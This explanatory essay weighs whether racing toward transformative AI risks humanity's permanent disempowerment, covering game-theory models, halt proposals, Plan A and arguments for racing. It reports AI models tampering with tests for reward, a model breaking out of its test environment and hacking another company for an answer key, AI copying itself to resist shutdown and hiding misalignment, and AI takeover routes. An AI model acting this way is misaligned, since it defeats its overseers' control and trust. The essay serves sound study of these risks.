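# Whether racing to build transformative AI risks the permanent disempowerment of humanity

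## What a race to transformative AI is, and what losing control for good would mean

In a race to transformative AI, companies and states each try to be first to build artificial intelligence powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power. Some researchers fear that such a race would leave too little time to make the technology safe, and that humanity could permanently lose the power to decide its own future. Others think that falling behind a rival is the greater danger, or that the fear of losing control is speculative. People on different sides often use the same words to mean different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

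### Transformative AI, AGI, superintelligence, alignment

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to classify AI systems by their effects rather than their likeness to a human mind. One of his examples is a system that speeds up technology enormously by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, though it may be poor at much else. Under his more concrete test, AI is transformative if, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, it could do the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of world wages.

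*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and draft its contracts would be a candidate. Definitions differ on how skilled that human must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, uses the median human, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic tasks, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the charter leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. These varied and vague definitions are one reason a few people think AGI has already arrived while others expect it decades from now.

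*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each outdoes humans in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the scale by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less.

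*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Developers train many systems by rewarding them for results, but the reward only approximates what they want. A system that earns reward when a program passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

### What makes the competition a race

In a race to transformative AI, each developer gains by arriving before the others and sets its pace by theirs. Companies in most industries compete without racing in this sense. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, lists what the first to reach AGI might gain: influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. It also describes a feedback loop. When one developer speeds up, the others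 feel pressure to do the same, even if they would rather be careful. In 2025 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win. The largest imaginable prize is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study based on role-playing exercises, describes races between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. All three can happen at once. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote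 President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they doubt that China's government shares this view, and therefore doubt that the two states are racing yet.

### Power over and power to

*Permanent disempowerment* is a lasting loss of humanity's power to decide its own future, whether or not humans survive. Arguments about it can fail by confusing two senses of "power", which Bales (2024) distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. *Power over* others is the extent to which a person can get them to do what they would not otherwise do. *Power to* act is the extent to which a broad range of actions is open to a person.

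Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales's example is a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He calls power over others domination when it is illegitimate, and in that case one side's gain is the other's loss. But one person can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients.

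AI systems could therefore become very powerful without humans becoming powerless. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gather power is that money, technology and energy help with almost any goal. But these resources give a system power to act, which is different from power over humans. Bales thinks that inferring human disempowerment directly from this reason confuses the two. The argument needs a further step to show why humans would lose power. AI systems might take power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. They might also acquire resources that humans need.

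Each possibility depends on different assumptions. AI systems would have reason to control humans only if they were powerful enough to do so but still weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force would also have to serve them better than trade, which is not obvious, since nations often find trade a better option than war. Competition for resources could arise outside the Goldilocks zone, but only if AI systems had goals so broad that more resources were always better. A system whose goal is to advise on one share trade within the next minute would not need a continent's worth of energy. Bales considers the existing arguments that AI systems would have such broad goals speculative and the whole matter unsettled.

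He also distinguishes *incapacitation*, in which people lose the means to build good lives for themselves, from *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. If humans kept most of the Earth's resources and flourished there while AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy, nobody would be incapacitated, but humanity would have no say in almost everything that happened. Permanent disempowerment is closest to disenfranchisement.

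Humanity could lose control for good if misaligned AI systems seized power against the wishes of the people who built them. It could also happen without any seizure, if companies, armies and governments handed one decision after another to AI until humans no longer understood the world well enough to steer it. Or a small group of people could use obedient AI to take power over everyone else. This last case doesn't fit Bales's definition of disenfranchisement well, because some humans would still be steering, even though humanity as a whole would not. Alignment alone would not prevent it, because a would-be dictator could use AI that faithfully does what its users intend.

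Extinction is the extreme case of disempowerment, because if no humans exist, they cannot decide anything. But humanity could survive and still be disempowered, much as chimpanzees survive in conditions that humans set for human purposes.

Permanent disempowerment requires *lock-in*, a state of affairs that nobody can undo from within. Peoples have lost control of their affairs and regained it many times, as when colonies became independent or dictators died. Even a successful AI takeover might not produce lock-in. Bales notes that a system could dominate humans while it still needed or feared them, then leave them alone once it no longer did. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why this would not happen.

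### The argument in steps

The philosopher Leonard Dung, one of Rendall's two co-authors, has separately cast the fear of AI as a chain of premises leading to humanity's permanent disempowerment by 2100. With a step about haste added from the joint paper, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans can build AI capable of taking control of the future from them.
2. Because the commercial and military incentives are strong and coordination is hard, someone will build it.
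3. Competitors in a hurry put less time and money into safety.
4. Some of this AI will therefore be misaligned and will try to take control.
5. It will succeed, and humans will not regain control.

In Dung's own version, misaligned AI comes about because alignment is hard and many builders would each have to get it right at the first attempt. Competition mainly explains why nobody abstains, and there is no step about haste. A reader can therefore accept either the claim that AI will disempower humanity or the claim that racing makes this more likely without accepting the other. For example, someone might think that careful, unhurried developers would fail too.

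If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and Dung invites readers to put their own probabilities on them. His final premise, that an AI capable of disempowering humanity will succeed if it tries, is close to true by definition, because he uses "capable" to mean that it would succeed. A reader who gives each of the other four premises 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, must give the conclusion at least 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, the figure is about 6 percent. These are lower bounds, since disempowerment could also come by other routes, such as deliberate misuse. Because "capable" is defined this way, doubts about whether humans could fight back or recover count against the first premise, that anyone can build AI capable in so strong a sense.

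Critics dispute every step of the argument, including its claims about how capable AI will become. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has dismissed existential danger from AI as "preposterously ridiculous". Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they leave open that AGI may turn out no more disruptive than the internet. Dung does not think an AI would need to be superintelligent to disempower humanity. He thinks it might be enough for it to outdo humans in a few areas that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

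One objection to the prediction that someone will build such AI is that states have restrained dangerous technologies before, most notably nuclear weapons. Dung thinks advanced AI would be harder to restrain. Nuclear weapons require large projects that outsiders can monitor, they add nothing to economic growth, and nobody doubts that they are dangerous, whereas advanced AI promises enormous profit and experts disagree about its danger.

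The dispute over racing is mainly about the effects of haste. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would shorten the time available for work on alignment, draw researchers and money away from it, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to stay well ahead, drew the opposite conclusion, that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. The RAND model cannot settle this because Abraham and colleagues assume a trade-off between speed and safety when they define acceleration as a faster approach that gives risk reduction a lower priority.

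Whether misaligned AI would try to take control depends largely on whether Bales's doubts about goals are right. Some philosophers also expect a sufficiently intelligent being to see what is right, but Rendall and colleagues answer that it might see this and not act on it. They also argue that people couldn't regain control by simply pulling the plug on a superintelligence, because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. But Bales points out that humans would have their own AI systems to fight with, and even somewhat weaker ones might make a grab for power too risky to attempt.

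### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation of why rational governments would build something even though it may ruin them. It also offers a reason to doubt that they will.

The explanation is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which took shape at RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police hold two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Betrayal brings each a lighter sentence whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

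*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AI with a simple model. Two countries each decide whether to pause or to race to superintelligence. If both pause, nothing changes. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The winner's AI may escape control, which is a disaster for both. Suppose winning with aligned AI is worth 10, losing to a rival's aligned AI is worth −10, disaster is worth −40 to each country, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

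| Prisoner's dilemma (10% chance of disaster) | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −13, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −13 | −4, −4 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −4 by racing and −13 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get −4 each, when they could have had 0 each if both had paused.

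In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, and otherwise prefers the rabbit. The model of the AI race becomes a stag hunt if the chance of disaster rises, say to 30 percent, and nothing else changes.

| Stag hunt (30% chance of disaster) | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −19, −5 |
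| **A races** | −5, −19 | −12, −12 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses (0 against −5), but still prefers to race if B races (−12 against −19). The game has two equilibria, one where both sides pause and one where both race. In either, neither side gains by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, the switch between the two games comes at a 20 percent chance of disaster.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues take a similar view. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of building it first, though countries may race even then. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. Which game it is still makes a large practical difference, because a treaty in a prisoner's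 dilemma has to punish cheating heavily enough to change the payoffs, whereas in a stag hunt each side mainly needs assurance that the other is keeping the agreement.

Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, and the two estimates may differ. If A puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and B puts it at 30 percent, A will race whatever B does. B, seeing this, would rather race than be the only one to pause.

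## The case against racing

Some opponents of racing think that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely at any speed, and they want development to halt. Others accept most of what advocates of racing believe but argue that a country that races will lose the security it was racing for.

### Halting because nobody can build it safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president.

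Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from how developers make modern AI. Developers train the system rather than writing out its rules of conduct. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but engineers cannot read the system's goals from those numbers, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar carries energy. Once people had the technology, they made sweeteners that carry almost no energy. A superintelligence would have much more freedom to satisfy whatever odd tastes training had left it with, and would probably use matter and energy that people need to live.

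Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method won't work for AI powerful enough to take over, because tests on weak systems only show how AI behaves when it can't. If the first system that could take over is misaligned, nobody gets to try again. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs.

On this view, even a careful company with a long lead would fail if it used anything like present methods. A race still makes things worse, because it brings transformative AI sooner, leaving less time to agree on a halt or find a different method. It also adds builders, any one of whom could cause the catastrophe, and makes a halt look like surrender, although the winner would not control what it had built.

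The two-country game described earlier shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose the chance of disaster is 95 percent and everything else stays the same. If both countries pause, each gets 0. If both race, each can expect −38, and a country that pauses while its rival races can expect −38.5. If its rival is going to race regardless, a country still does better by racing, but only by half a point. Each would do 38 points better if they agreed to pause than if both raced.

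The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants a similar policy. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *Close the Gates* (2024) he argues that AI superior to humans in every area would probably be uncontrollable, and that humanity can choose not to build it. He proposes hard limits on the computation used to train or run any AI system. Companies could still develop AI that people understand and control below those limits.

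MIRI's governance agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares four courses for governments: light regulation like today's, a US national project to build transformative AI first, mutual threats of sabotage, and an "off switch" followed by a halt. The off switch is the legal and technical infrastructure that states would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. MIRI considers the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on every course except the off switch and halt.

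Later that year Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could still use today's AI. The treaty would stop all work that advances general capabilities because, according to MIRI, nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The halt would last until development could proceed safely, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes the race as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from building machines that go rogue, but AI's benefits tempt each side to continue.

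Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than the evidence allows. According to Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar reviewed that evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The case for a joint halt does not depend on near-certainty, though, because the two-country game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 20 percent.

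### Racing against one's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a bad choice even for the likely winner. They define a racing country as one whose AI policy aims above all to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids anything that might slow its own developers and tries to slow developers elsewhere.

They find four assumptions behind such a policy: (1) AGI is feasible soon, (2) whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, (3) a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and (4) some rival is already racing or will be. They grant all four at first, and later question the second and fourth.

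The table below combines four payoff matrices that follow the paper's argument. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country, but only their order is meant to matter.

| Outcome for one country | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
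| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side earns 4 by racing rather than 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then give three arguments for lowering the value of a mutual race. One is that alignment would remove only one of several possible causes of catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. Besides the three routes to disempowerment described earlier (takeover by misaligned AI, takeover by people with obedient AI, and a gradual handover of decisions), they fear that a state might start a war to keep a rival from getting AGI, or that a series of AI-driven shocks might weaken societies until they collapse.

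Solving alignment would prevent only a takeover by misaligned AI, and several of the other dangers could come long after the first AGI. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23 percent. But the risks may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that reducing some may increase others, since AI that does exactly what its users want is less likely to rebel but more useful to a would-be dictator.

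They look most closely at nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence works because each side could strike back after an attack. AI might locate the submarines and missiles needed for that second strike, and swarms of autonomous weapons might knock out command posts. Even a false belief that a rival could do this would put nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. Commanders who relied on AI would also have less time to think. In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), language models showed a worrying tendency towards nuclear escalation. A race leaves diplomats less time to deal with these dangers.

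The next argument is that politics moves too slowly for a race. Averting misuse or a preventive war takes laws, treaties and institutions, and better software cannot make a legislature deliberate many times faster. Racing also encourages secrecy, so the public knows less about the issues it is supposed to debate.

The last of the three is a reply to a common defence of racing, that safety researchers need advanced AI to study, so slowing AI down would slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can indicate that the next system will fall outside that range, but that is of little use to a developer who cannot stop. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also get half as much time to learn from each generation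 of AI before a stronger one replaces it.

All three arguments depend on the assumption that racers give up some safety for speed, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from earlier work. But the arguments also understate the case against racing, because they lower the payoff only where both sides race, and a country racing alone would face several of the same dangers.

Critics of racing also question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. That might require a large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. A rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, or steal the model. AI companies reach level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and stopping a determined state takes level five. A rival that thought it was losing could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

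An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI research and so produces still better AI, might quickly create a large lead. But it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would hold the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in the third column racing is still weakly dominant. A country that races does as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The argument therefore depends on the last column, where cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and turns the game into a stag hunt.

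Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take cooperation to mean joint safety research, shared testing standards, and perhaps an agreement, backed by checks and penalties, not to build AGI yet. They are undecided about a deterrence scheme proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. The scheme might gain time, but if AI projects became hard to hack, missile strikes might be the only threat left.

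One objection to holding back is that a rival may race regardless. Some opponents of racing decline to say what a country should do if it were certain of this. They argue that no government is certain, and that a country that races gives its rival a reason to race, so fear of a race can cause one. They also note that human extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. If it is, a mutual race could have a worse payoff than letting the rival win, which would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races.

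### How a decisive advantage defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the main reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, is a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the advantage is real and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival, then consider what would follow.

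The advantage would be decisive only if the jump in power were sudden, since otherwise rivals could keep up or step in. The advantage would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that expected such an advantage would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might risk a limited war to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might escape this danger and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but its power use, construction and supply chains would reveal a project of that size. Or the rivals might think they can win, but then the race is too close for the leader to spend any time on safety. Espionage poses a similar problem, because rivals keep pace if they can steal the research and have more reason to attack if they can't.

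Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would bring a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over work that looks harmless. They worry more about miscalculation. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A cyberattack might already have crippled one side without its knowledge. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States already risk conflict.

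If the leader avoids war, it still has to control what it builds. A system able to defeat every army on Earth could also defeat the state that made it. To outpace all rivals, the system would also have to improve so fast that methods of control might not keep up. This is a good reason to think the risk is higher if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman go further when they sum up and call the probability high, although they say elsewhere that they take no position on it. Someone who already thought the risk tiny could accept their reasoning and still think the risk small.

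Even a superintelligence under human control could threaten democracy in the country that built it. Whoever commanded it, whether a company, an official or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Advocates of an American project hope to protect liberal democracy from China, but Katzke and Futerman argue that its survival would then depend on the goodwill of a few people who had built the system quickly, in secret and without asking the public.

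Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety has the same problem. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the US government would want to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

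Rendall and colleagues describe a *triple risk*: a country that races may be overtaken, it may provoke a war, or everyone may lose control of AI. Only the loss of control is new, since earlier arms races also produced losers and wars. They add that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, but that one country's success could also spread. No government wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that solved alignment would have reason to share the solution. Similarly, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

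In Katzke and Futerman's version of the stag hunt, two countries get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They argue that because joint restraint is so much better than racing, a treaty could work even if its inspectors sometimes missed cheating.

How much trust a treaty needs depends on the payoffs, however. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, then with these payoffs holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the threshold is 33 percent. In the stag hunt described earlier, where the chance of disaster was 30 percent, it is 58 percent. All three games are stag hunts, but a government that saw a 40 percent chance of its rival keeping its word would hold back in the first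 two and race in the third.

*The Manhattan Trap* also addresses only people who expect a decisive advantage. A government that wants better AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons can accept the whole argument and continue developing AI. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The sequel, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A because it recommends the plan, but it does not predict that it will happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks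 people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

Kokotajlo explained the plan in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He thinks humans would then more likely than not lose control under race conditions. As a warning, he cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Future systems with longer-term goals could misbehave on a far larger scale and might hide their misalignment until it was too late.

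Plan A has four principles:

- **Buy time.** The two countries ban intelligence explosions and let capabilities rise only in step.
- **Publish the research.** Developers reveal how they train frontier AI, so that outsiders can check for danger and for hidden loyalties.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that no single project can dominate.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has added since it began.

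The last principle addresses the growth of compute during a slowdown. A race that resumed years later might start with ten or a hundred times as much compute and go even faster. The proposal is to give each side kill switches for the other's new data centres, or to put the centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. American centres might go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada.

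In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Developers would keep these systems in guarded data centres, where other AIs would monitor them, and would put vast numbers of the systems to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years. Society would still change quickly during the slowdown, with the economy roughly doubling each year and only 8 percent of Americans still having jobs by 2036–37.

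In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but speaks for himself, explains why the plan does not call for a longer wait. One reason is that treaties tend to collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in 2026. A cheating government might also hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and by the plan's calculations, a secret project on that scale would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous AI on ordinary university hardware. Alexander also argues, though the plan's main text does not, that a longer wait would prolong the world's exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

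The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even then, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent. Together, these estimates imply only about a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe under it. The chance of adoption is a rough guess, and Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

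### What critics say about Plan A

Many of the criticisms of Plan A came from readers who share the AI Futures Project's fears. One reader, commenting on the project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, objected that the plan monitors large data centres but lets ideas circulate, so someone might discover a way to train AI efficiently enough that modest hardware would do. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, much as the United States restricted knowledge of military radar. The project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, and that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. Another commenter pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew such an efficient training method, each could run a superintelligence without the other finding out.

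Other critics doubt that the plan is politically feasible. A reader of AI Futures Project's own blog objected that the plan needs leaders to accept the safety community's picture of AI by 2028, including its link to rivalry with China. He also asked why a government that believed superintelligence was coming wouldn't take over the companies building it.

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered in Semafor that he does not oppose growth, but that people have to avoid the dangers to enjoy it. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten made the narrower objection that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, slowing it down would delay useful inventions and gain nothing. Alexander accepts that he would then be wrong about everything, because his case for delay assumes that transformative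 AI is close.

The plan could also fail at its final step. Around 2040, once the authors expect people to be very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments would give those systems final say over nuclear weapons and other instruments of state power. Humans would still make everyday policy, and the AI could refuse a coup or a reckless launch. But if people were wrong about alignment, they would have voluntarily given up the power that the plan was meant to protect.

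### Where the two views part

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want the United States and China to stop racing, but they would use the time differently. Plan A would have AI systems do safety research while their own alignment remained unproven, and would rely on containment to make up for that. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would distrust this research because the systems would come from the same opaque training methods. MIRI would stop before anyone built them. Plan A warns that a treaty lasting decades could fail before humans solved alignment on their own.

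In the discussion on LessWrong, one advocate of a longer halt suggested using the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo doubted that this could reach most people even within sixty years. Another participant proposed letting research continue while governments tightly restricted computing power, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years. That would reverse Plan A's policy of expanding computing power while holding back algorithms.

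The case for a halt and the case from national self-interest also depend on different facts. If alignment were easy, Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument would fail, but the dangers of war and concentrated power would remain. If superintelligence gave no country a decisive advantage, the premise of *The Manhattan Trap* would be false, but a misaligned system could still escape control. Rendall and colleagues hope that countries will share alignment methods, but someone must first find one that works, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect from present techniques.

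The AI Futures Project does not claim to have settled how long to wait. Its document includes a longer shutdown, Plan S, and the group acknowledged in replies to readers that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

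## The case for racing to stay ahead

MIRI's proposed halt and Plan A need rival countries to stop or slow down together. People who favour racing doubt that this will happen, and they fear that if only the more scrupulous side holds back, a dictatorship could reach superintelligence first. It could then disempower everyone else permanently, even if its AI obeyed every order. They therefore think a free country has to get there first, preferably with time to spare.

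### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case at length in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. According to a course page from Aalborg University, he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him that April, after he raised security concerns. He later founded an AI investment fund, so he has a financial stake in the progress he predicts.

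Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the whole war killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. He expects the advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrence, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every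 enemy missile.

Such power would also let a dictator rule forever. Dictatorships have always ended eventually, and the people a dictator depends on can turn against him. Robot soldiers and police would never mutiny, and AI could use near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right, but he wants democracies to win because they let people discover and correct their mistakes, which a locked-in regime would not.

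He warned Americans not to dismiss China as a competitor. Its chips were less advanced but good enough, it could steal the algorithms it lacked, and in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would help with safety. He accepts that controlling superintelligence will be hard and that developers may have to slow down at critical moments. A country that is well ahead can use up part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of its compute to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this, but that with a two-month lead the United States would almost certainly rush ahead for fear of China.

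Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty fanciful. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months of secret AI work could bring dominance, the temptation to cheat would be enormous. He would therefore negotiate only once the United States was clearly going to win. It would then promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. The model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they did not build the bomb.

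### From a democratic coalition to White House policy

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an entente, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's security interests, regardless of one's ethics or view of China.

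Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives more detail on how the coalition would work. He imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drones and so on. He says a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny both to adversaries, and defend one another. They would also coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would.

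The news site The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing" in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). But by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a racing country avoids anything that might slow its own developers. Amodei does not advocate racing in this sense, because he wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. Export controls would slow rivals enough to leave time for these safeguards. They would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competition.

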